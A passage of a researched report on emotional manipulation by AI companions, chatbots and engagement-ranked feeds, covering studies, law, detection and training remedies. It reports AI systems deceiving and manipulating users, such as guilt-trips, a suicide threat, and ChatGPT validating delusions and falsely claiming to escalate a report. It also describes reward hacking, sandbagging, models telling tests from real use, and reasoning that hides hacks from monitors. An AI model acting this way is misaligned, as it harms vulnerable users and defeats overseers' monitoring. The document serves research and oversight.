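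Chai is also some evidence against blaming engagement rewards alone. In 2023 its developers described training a reward model on users' reactions and using it to choose among possible replies, which they said made conversations up to 70% longer. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used any. Its system may have changed before the audit, and one app isn't enough to draw a firm conclusion. Still, Meta's experiment with hearts also showed that training on users' reactions can make a chatbot say goodbye too often instead of pressing users to stay.

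Users are another source of emotional pressure. Character.AI offers millions of user-created characters, and the researchers picked popular ones for their test. A character written as a possessive boyfriend will act possessively without any training for engagement. Selection could then have a similar effect to a reward, because characters that hold people's attention become popular and the app shows them to more people.

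Other cases are clearly designed. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes the message Character.AI showed people who tried to delete their accounts, which appealed to their feelings about what they would lose. The message was fixed interface text, so a person must have written or approved it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, 2025) notes that Meta's internal chatbot rules explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations. Reuters had reported that these included conversations with children. Outsiders learned of the rules from a leaked document, not by testing the chatbots.

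For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Some used companion apps, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Their companions ended nearly every message with a question, asked for reassurance and acted jealous. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

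One woman's AI companion threatened to kill himself if she left him. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book, so the threat may have come from the character's description. A second woman's companion used to block her angrily during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

The company chose to limit free messages, but the interviews don't show whether anyone meant the quarrels to push people past the limit or whether a model learned to start them. Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as designed to hold on to users, but they studied the conversations, not how companies built the systems. They also recruited some participants because those people had posted publicly about AI relationships, so the study shows that these things happen but not how often.

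### Whether companions make people feel better or worse

Defenders of companion apps argue that users want warmth and that lonely people benefit from it. After the farewell study came out, a Replika spokesperson told *Wired* that the app lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. De Freitas doesn't object to attachment in itself. In *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), he says it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient.

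There is good evidence that AI companions help in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better well-being than those who weren't.

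In another study that the review covers, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. After three weeks, they found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships.

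*PRISM-X* found that ordinary people give higher ratings to chatbots that act like friends, but these chatbots may not help them for long. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that made a model more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity. The friendlier versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with the more distant ones. This benefit shrank with repeated use, and people's longer-term psychological and social health did not improve.

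The findings on heavy use are more worrying but harder to interpret. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment lasting several weeks in which people who used a chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts less contact with other people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. Averages may also hide large differences between users, since *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects depend on people's age, attachment style and how they use the app.

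Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed as many as 18 American adults who used general chatbots for emotional support, often because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden friends. Participants described real help and growing dependence. One said they wished they had a person to talk to instead. The researchers argue that these chatbots are optimized for engagement at users' expense, but interviews with users can't show what a company trained its model to do.

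Taking a companion away can also hurt users. De Freitas and other researchers compared Reddit posts, 54,861 in all, from before and after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and OpenAI introduced the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. People who post about chatbots on Reddit are probably more attached to them than most users are. Still, a company that makes its product less clingy or flattering may upset its most dependent users.

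Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is an addiction. A July 2026 review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots and that researchers often borrow their criteria from gaming or internet use. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat it as an established disorder. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* does call it an addiction, but acknowledges critics who see too little evidence that it disrupts people's lives. Someone who talks to a companion for three hours a day may be addicted, or may be lonely and helped by it.

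The benefits to lonely people are a good argument for companion apps, but a much weaker one for manipulative goodbyes. People in the experiments felt better because a chatbot seemed to listen, and an app can provide that without pressuring them to stay. Flourish answered goodbyes without any of the six tactics, though nobody has tested whether it relieves loneliness as well as the other apps do.

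### Anger in ranked feeds

A feed that ranks posts by engagement usually predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, then adds up the predictions:

score = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3 + …

Each p is the probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, as predicted by an algorithm that learns from past behavior. Each w is the weight, or number of points, that people at the company choose to give that reaction.

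In 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 3% chance of reacting angrily to a political post, the photo scores 0.10 and the political post scores 0.15. The political post therefore appears higher, even though the user is less likely to react to it.

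In 2021, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post* reported from internal documents that Facebook had given extra weight to emoji reactions, including the angry face, because posts that drew many of them kept people more engaged. By 2019 the company's own data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't fall. In this case at least, the problem began when people at Facebook decided to reward the anger that the algorithm had learned to predict.

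Smitha Milli and colleagues studied Twitter from outside the company in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, they collected tweets from the personalized feeds of about 800 users and the tweets each user would have seen in a chronological feed. The users rated the emotions in both sets and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

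Of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they liked these tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Overall, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

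This helps answer Carroll and colleagues' question about whether angry posts would spread under almost any ranking. Here, most of the anger was present without the algorithm, which added ten percentage points. Part of that difference may arise because the personalized feed included tweets from accounts people didn't follow.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other political side. Like the walking app, the algorithm needed no data on anyone's feelings, but Twitter's engineers had set its weights. The weights they published in 2023 counted a reply as much as 27 likes, and people often reply to posts that annoy them.

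Seeing more anger in a feed doesn't necessarily make people much angrier. In a 2012 experiment, published in 2014, Facebook and Cornell University researchers removed some positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without asking them. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The largest effect had a Cohen's d of 0.02, or a change of about one word in a thousand.

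Later experiments on politics had different results. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. This shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points out of 100. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so the second experiment is probably the better test of hostile content, though it was short.

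### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, covers manipulation and can apply to companion apps and feeds, unlike the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. To use it against a company, a regulator must show that an AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have had the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The regulator must also show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

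A fear-of-missing-out message after a goodbye might pass most of these tests. In the experiments, it kept people who would otherwise have left, and it arguably deceives them if the chatbot has nothing to add. But staying 80 seconds longer is not significant harm. A regulator would need evidence that such messages make people lose sleep, money or relationships over months. De Freitas and colleagues leave that question to future research. A companion chatbot that threatens suicide would be a stronger case.

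The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove the company meant to distort anyone's behavior. This matters because a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on people's ratings, as the European Commission's guidelines accept. A company could still argue that its chatbot's pleading was accidental and therefore not "purposefully" manipulative.

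California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Companies must also have a published procedure for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

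An early draft of the law would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that part. The final law may well cover the suicide threat that Chen and Hiniker describe, but it does not cover a chatbot that begs an adult to stay.

According to Karpas, lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, and most of these bills also focus on disclosure. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told her that focusing on disclosure misses the point because very few users think they are talking to a person. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, for example, knew that his companion was virtual, and she acknowledged it too, but he still felt that she existed. Virginia's legislature may take a different approach.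 The principles for new laws in its technology commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (JCOTS, 2026) include focusing on design features rather than content.

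## How emotional manipulation can be detected

Laws against manipulation are of little use unless someone can detect it. A test might provide evidence that a system manipulates people, that the manipulation harms them, or that training with a particular reward caused it. Most tests address only the first of these, and many do so only with simulated users.

### Benchmarks and company tests

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that researchers send to a model to count how often its replies show a certain behavior. *DarkBench* (2025) covers six "dark patterns", a web designers' term for features that trick users. The researchers described each pattern, wrote prompts likely to provoke it, and used language models to write similar ones, for a total of 660. They sent these to 14 models and used other models to grade the replies. A company can easily run such a benchmark on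 every new version of a chatbot. But grading single replies can't detect a guilt trip that builds over ten messages.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in four-turn conversations based on 1,000 invented situations. GPT-4o plays a user who wants comfort or advice and has a described personality and weak spots. Another copy of GPT-4o then scores the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics, for a maximum total of 150. This judge also reads the thoughts the model writes before each reply, so a score can reflect a plan that never appeared in the replies.

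Four of the 13 models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. No model flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations. Scores for encouraging dependence averaged between 2 and 3 points, and the behavior was most common when users wanted emotional support.

The four high-scoring models are also among the most capable, though GPT-5.4 is just as capable and scored lower. Yue and colleagues suggest that capability raises the risk and that good training can offset it. But they measured capability with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's preferences between their replies, so the pattern could also mean that people prefer the kind of reply the judge rates as manipulative.

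A total of 30 is hard to interpret. Two of the most common tactics were "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging" (deliberately holding back). Simulated users were no less independent with models that scored higher on deception, and slightly more independent with models that scored higher on sandbagging. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, both scores went up. They think this may reflect cautious wording, in which case the total includes some caution miscounted as manipulation.

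The scores for emotional tactics make more sense. With the same instruction, DeepSeek's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Both scores rose when the researchers gave DeepSeek goals such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. Simulated users also gave in more when these scores were higher. However, a judge who sees the chatbot plead and the user give in within the same transcript may let one affect how they score the other.

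AI companies run their own tests, but these often measure what a model can do for someone who wants to manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behavior in severely harmful ways. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accordingly puts harmful manipulation in its chapter on misuse, next to biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model could pass such tests and still have learned to flatter lonely users because flattery keeps them coming back.

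A benchmark from the research organization FAR.AI instructs models to talk users into something plainly harmful and counts how often they try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly ever refused. These figures measure how often models obey a harmful instruction, which matters for scams, but they are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when nobody has told it to manipulate anyone.

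### Judge models and rare behavior

The judges in these benchmarks can evaluate any transcript, including those of real conversations. A judge is usually a language model that receives the text and a definition of the behavior, then outputs a label or a score. It can process far more text than people can read. But it has only the text, which often doesn't show whether a compliment was deserved or whether the user would have endorsed the influence. Judges can also be inconsistent. Anthropic researchers found that one of their judges sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and that it treated identical advice differently depending on whether the chatbot had added a phrase like "but you know best".

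Even so, judges can catch bad cases. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed the whole exchange of over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks.

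The rarer manipulation is, the more conversations a judge has to read to be likely to find it. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's conversations are manipulative and that the judge always recognizes them. The chance that n randomly chosen conversations include at least one manipulative conversation is 1 − 0.98^n, which first exceeds 95% at n = 149. If the judge recognizes only half of the manipulative conversations, it has a 1% chance of detecting manipulation in each randomly chosen conversation and needs to read 299 for a 95% chance of detecting any.

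False alarms are a bigger problem than sample size. If a judge reads 10,000 conversations, catches half of the manipulative ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it could raise up to 100 false alarms.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Manipulative conversations caught | Clean conversations wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 98 | 51% |
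| 0.2% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.02% | 1 | 100 | 1% |

When 2% of conversations are manipulative, about half of the alarms are real, which is good enough for an investigation. At 0.02%, a person who checks every alarm will read about a hundred harmless conversations for each manipulative one. Anyone who reports only the share of flagged conversations will get roughly 1% in both of the lower rows, even though manipulation is ten times as common in one as in the other.

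All of this assumes that the sample comes from conversations in which the behavior can occur. If a chatbot manipulates only people who sound gullible, and no test prompt sounds gullible, adding more prompts will not help detect it. This is probably why public benchmarks missed the models that Williams and Carroll trained to exploit 2% of users. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could also go undetected, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now make this distinction more often.

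### Audits of real conversations

Researchers can also examine real conversations, which contain whatever cues real users give. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude over about a week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment", which is broader than manipulation. A conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each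 group, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading individual users' chats.

Opus found a severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In most of these, the chatbot had validated what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, it told people who thought they were being stalked or watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. One conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in a mental health crisis.

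In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the harm had already happened, because the user had taken on a false belief and in some cases acted on it. Another sign was regret from some users who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human raters', but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as mild counts as agreement. The filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. False alarms can greatly inflate the rate of something this rare. A rate of 0.076% means 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140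 would be mistakes.

These figures also don't measure how often chatbots manipulate users. Someone may regret sending a breakup message that she asked a chatbot to write, but the chatbot did what she asked. Conversely, a chatbot's plea not to log off could manipulate a user without causing any of the distorted beliefs the judge was checking for. De Freitas and colleagues audited chatbots' responses to farewells for that one tactic and found it easily.

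Sharma and colleagues ran the same judge on more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The most useful finding for the question of rewards is that conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether they involved false beliefs, outsourced value judgments or outsourced actions. Users also gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, but much lower ratings when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it.

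People seem to like these conversations unless they find out that something went wrong, and those who have come to believe something false often don't find out. Training a chatbot on such ratings would reward it for continuing to validate these users. The evidence isn't conclusive, though it comes from real users rather than simulated ones. It compares different conversations, not different replies to the same message, so the ratings may be higher just because people who bring a cherished theory to a chatbot give thumbs-ups more readily.

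### Trials with people

Showing that a behavior harms people usually takes an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to the suspect system or a comparison, and measure their beliefs, choices or well-being. The trials of farewell messages and of advisers with a hidden goal worked this way.

A trial's result depends heavily on its comparison group. To separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, a trial needs a group that talks to a chatbot arguing openly and honestly for the same option. Neither Google DeepMind's experiment nor the one by Sabour and colleagues included such a group.

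Researchers also can't ethically test for serious harm, such as whether a chatbot can ruin a marriage, so their trials measure small, short-lived effects. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for example, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) measured how far a manipulative chatbot shifted people's ratings of a belief. It is a matter of judgment whether such shifts predict the effects of months of use.

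Averages also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot severely harms only 2% of its users, lowering their well-being by one standard deviation (the typical spread between people). The average over all users then falls by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of AI companions had 183 people in total. Researchers can instead recruit people who are likely to be vulnerable, but only if they can identify them in advance.

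### Testing the reward before training

Developers can check for emotional manipulation before the chatbot is finished. A reward model can score any text, so they can compare its scores for a flattering reply and a blunt one. They can also examine the reward model's training data. At Meta, a word count would have revealed the link between "bye" and hearts before training started.

A more thorough check is best-of-N sampling. A model writes N replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the selected replies show more clearly what the reward model scores highly, without training a new chatbot.

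Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering answer, for example by asking what to do about a personal dilemma, and kept the 360 most likely to get such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a judge labeled them. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering.

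The reward model therefore did little to encourage the behavior, but it didn't discourage it either. This is better than users' thumbs-ups would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had also trained the reward model to reward honesty and harmlessness. However, this test used the erratic judge described above, and random errors in its labels would make a real effect look smaller.

Best-of-N sampling can only reveal preferences for replies that the current model already writes. Before Meta trained its chatbot on hearts, 0.72% of its replies contained "bye". If every message were equally likely to get such a reply, about a fifth of batches of 32 replies would include one, and the test would probably have exposed the problem. A tactic that appears once in 10,000 replies would turn up in only 0.3% of batches, but a long training run could still sample it and gradually reinforce it.

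### Signals inside the model

A language model computes each word using long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity. Researchers can search this activity for patterns that accompany a behavior. For example, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activity alone whether a reply is sycophantic or honest.

Anthropic researchers introduced a related tool, persona vectors, in 2025. To make one for sycophancy, they have a model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to flatter the user and once with instructions not to. They average the internal activity in each case and subtract:

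v = (average activity when flattering) − (average activity when not flattering)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activity. A new reply with activity h gets the score h·v/|v|, which measures how far h extends along v. A developer can compute the score while the model is still writing.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* used a direction of this kind to score training data. The researchers who made a chatbot more or less relationship-seeking did so by pushing its internal activity along such a direction. That is good evidence that the direction they found helps produce the behavior rather than merely accompanying it.

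These methods are limited because someone has to name the trait and supply examples. Activity along a direction for flattery may look normal when a booking chatbot hides a failure by raising doubts about the weather in New York. A high score also doesn't prove manipulation, since sincere praise for good work may produce similar internal activity. Outsiders can measure this activity only in models that developers have published. The models that Williams and Carroll trained would be a good test of these methods.

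### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read that too. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this on OpenAI models that were writing code, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Some models cheated on the tasks, and a judge that read their reasoning could be far better at catching them than one that saw only their actions and answers. The judge could be a weaker model than the one it monitored.

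Monitoring a model's reasoning works only as long as the reasoning stays candid, and developers can make it less candid by punishing the model for what it writes there. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which training pressure on the reasoning cut mentions of reward hacking by 61%, while signs of actual hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

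Developers sometimes train against a model's written reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

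Emotional manipulation is probably harder to detect in a model's written reasoning than cheating on coding tasks. A plan to fake a test result may well appear in the reasoning. But the reasoning of Williams and Carroll's model mostly justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a monitor for manipulation would have to compare the reasoning with the user's actual situation.

### Whether users notice

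People do not reliably notice manipulation, but some chatbot users have found ways to detect flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users there noticed stock phrases, such as calling every question beautiful or fantastic. They tested the chatbot on things they already knew, and one user gave it bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Some pretended to be a different person. Others asked a second chatbot, or rephrased a question and looked for contradictions in the answers.

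Several of these tests are clever, and they resemble what researchers do. But the study found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it shows how people notice sycophancy but not how often they do. Most of the methods also require someone to be suspicious already. Some users didn't mind sycophancy, and people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted a chatbot that affirmed them. Noshin and colleagues argue that developers therefore shouldn't eliminate it altogether. That seems too generous, since a chatbot can affirm someone's feelings without agreeing with their mistakes.

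In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, few of the participants who got emotional advice from manipulative chatbots mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used an early version of their manipulative chatbot, many had noticed the manipulation because it was so blatant. One said that the chatbot seemed to be pushing, "but I didn't know how". The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

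In one experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden goal. Some of them also saw warnings from a system called DISARM, which labeled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained what goal the chatbot might be pursuing. People who saw these warnings shifted 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than people who didn't. They also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased and its intentions as worse.

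People can therefore resist manipulation much better once somebody points it out, which also means that people who weren't warned missed a good deal of it. It is less clear how the warnings would work in ordinary use. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the result can't show how often DISARM would wrongly flag an honest one, or whether people would then distrust good advice. The warnings' usefulness would also depend on how rare manipulation is.

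People can also be slow to notice manipulation. Brooks realized what had happened only after nearly a month. When he tried to report it through the chat, ChatGPT responded that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which was false, according to Adler.

### Whether the reward caused it

None of the methods that examine a finished chatbot can establish that it learned to manipulate from a reward. In Sharma and colleagues' ratings data, for example, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may be the cause, but the increase took months, and more users disclosed that they were vulnerable over the same period. Users may also have come to trust the chatbot more, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The researchers decline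 to name a cause.

To show that the reward caused the manipulative behavior, developers have to train at least two versions of the system from the same starting model, changing only the reward, and give them the same tests. They should repeat the training several times because a tactic may emerge in one run but not another. The tests have to include the kind of user whose reactions would reward the behavior. If real people then do worse with one version than with the other, the comparison also shows that the reward caused harm.

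Meta's experiment varied only the weight on hearts, so that weight almost certainly caused the goodbyes. With little extra work, the company could have had a judge count flattery or guilt trips in the same replies. OpenAI apparently tested each change in its GPT-4o update separately, so it may be able to compare how much the model flattered people with and without the reward for thumbs-ups.

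## How training can reduce or rule out manipulation

If such a comparison shows that a reward has taught a chatbot to mislead people, its developers will want to reward something else. One weakness of ordinary ratings is that people give them before they know how things turned out. The rating therefore depends on what they expect to happen, and the reply itself shapes that expectation. For example, a shopper who is wrongly told that a television has 8K resolution is happy with the advice until she plugs the television in and discovers the error.

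### Ratings given after the outcome

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating later. Exposing real people to bad outcomes would be costly and unethical, so the researchers simulate both the people and the outcomes. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the television turning out not to have 8K. A simulated rater compares the conversation with another one only after this step, and the chatbot learns from these comparisons.

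The two kinds of rating differ in whose prediction of the outcome counts:

early rating = expected benefit, given what the shopper believes after the conversation

late rating = expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts

A chatbot can raise the early rating by making the shopper believe something false, but this doesn't raise the late rating as long as the simulator predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation. The simulator's mistakes don't reward the chatbot for lying either, because the chatbot's words don't affect them.

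Liang and colleagues measured a shopper's actual benefit by scoring buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. When a small Llama model learned from early ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop using replies from one of two trained models.

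| Measure | Trained on early ratings | Trained on late ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A company that collected only thumbs-ups at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

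Shopping suits this method unusually well because it is easy to check whether a television has 8K. To rate advice about leaving a partner, the simulator would have to predict how two people's lives would go. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. The benefit also carried over only weakly to sycophancy. On a public benchmark, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on early ratings and 0.667 after training on late ones.

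Hindsight ratings also fail when the influence changes the person who gives them. Once Bob had been converted to conspiracy theories, he would rate his conversion highly no matter how long the researchers waited.

### Asking people what is good for them

A feed can rank posts by what people say they want instead of what they click on, as Milli and colleagues did when they reordered tweets. These answers are probably closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues call the reflective side of a user. But people judge one post at a time, so their answers can't show what a year of such posts does to them.

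In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to measure effects over days or weeks, such as regret and progress toward people's own goals. They propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could also choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to justify its objections, and the user could overrule it.

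The main technical obstacle is credit assignment, which means working out which action caused a later result. Suppose a user has 60 conversations with a chatbot in a month and then fills in a questionnaire about her well-being. Her score has gone up, but that may be because she changed jobs. Even if the chatbot did help, the score doesn't show which conversations made the difference. A heart reaction is rare, but it is tied to a particular reply. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that training tends to drift back to whatever signal is plentiful.

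Their paper argues for a policy and does not report a trained model. Letting people choose the mode avoids paternalism, but someone who depends on a chatbot's flattery is probably the least likely to turn on a mode that withholds it.

### Weaker optimization

Developers can also keep a faulty reward and pursue it less hard. Meta did this by putting a lower weight on hearts, which produced fewer needless goodbyes. Most chatbot training also includes a penalty for drifting from the model that training started with:

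objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed. The best policy for this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The choice of β can determine whether a rare manipulative tactic stays rare. Suppose the original model writes a guilt trip in one reply out of 1,000, and a guilt trip earns one point more than any other reply. With β at 0.5, training to the optimum makes guilt trips 0.7% of replies. With β at 0.2 they become 13%, and with β at 0.1 they become 96%.

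The rule applies to each message separately, so the penalty gives vulnerable people no extra protection. If guilt trips raised the reward by one point only with the gameable 2% of users, those users would still get them 13% of the time with β at 0.2. The penalty also doesn't remove habits the model already had. If the model was already sycophantic after learning to imitate examples, penalizing drift helps keep it sycophantic.

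Picking the best of several replies gives a firmer limit. Whatever the reward model prefers, choosing the best of four replies can make a tactic at most four times as common, because at least one of the four must already use it. But if developers train the model on the chosen replies and repeat the process, the limit grows fourfold with each round. After five rounds it allows a 1,024-fold increase, so it no longer prevents a tactic that began in one in 1,000 replies from appearing in all of them.

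Another option is to count users' reactions only when a reply is helpful enough. For example, an honest reply might score 0.8 for helpfulness and have a 0.1 predicted chance of receiving a heart, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance. If hearts have a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply gets the higher total, 0.87 to 0.83. If hearts count only above a helpfulness score of 0.7, the flattering reply's total falls to 0.6. This rule would probably have stopped Meta's chatbot from answering greetings with farewells. It would do less against a comforting falsehood that the helpfulness model can't recognize. Training would also favor replies just above the threshold, much as Williams and Carroll's model learned from conversations that their filter missed.

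### No credit for changing the person

A more ambitious approach lets the system pursue its reward, except for any part that comes from changing the person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ask designers to name the "delicate" parts of a situation, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as someone's political beliefs.

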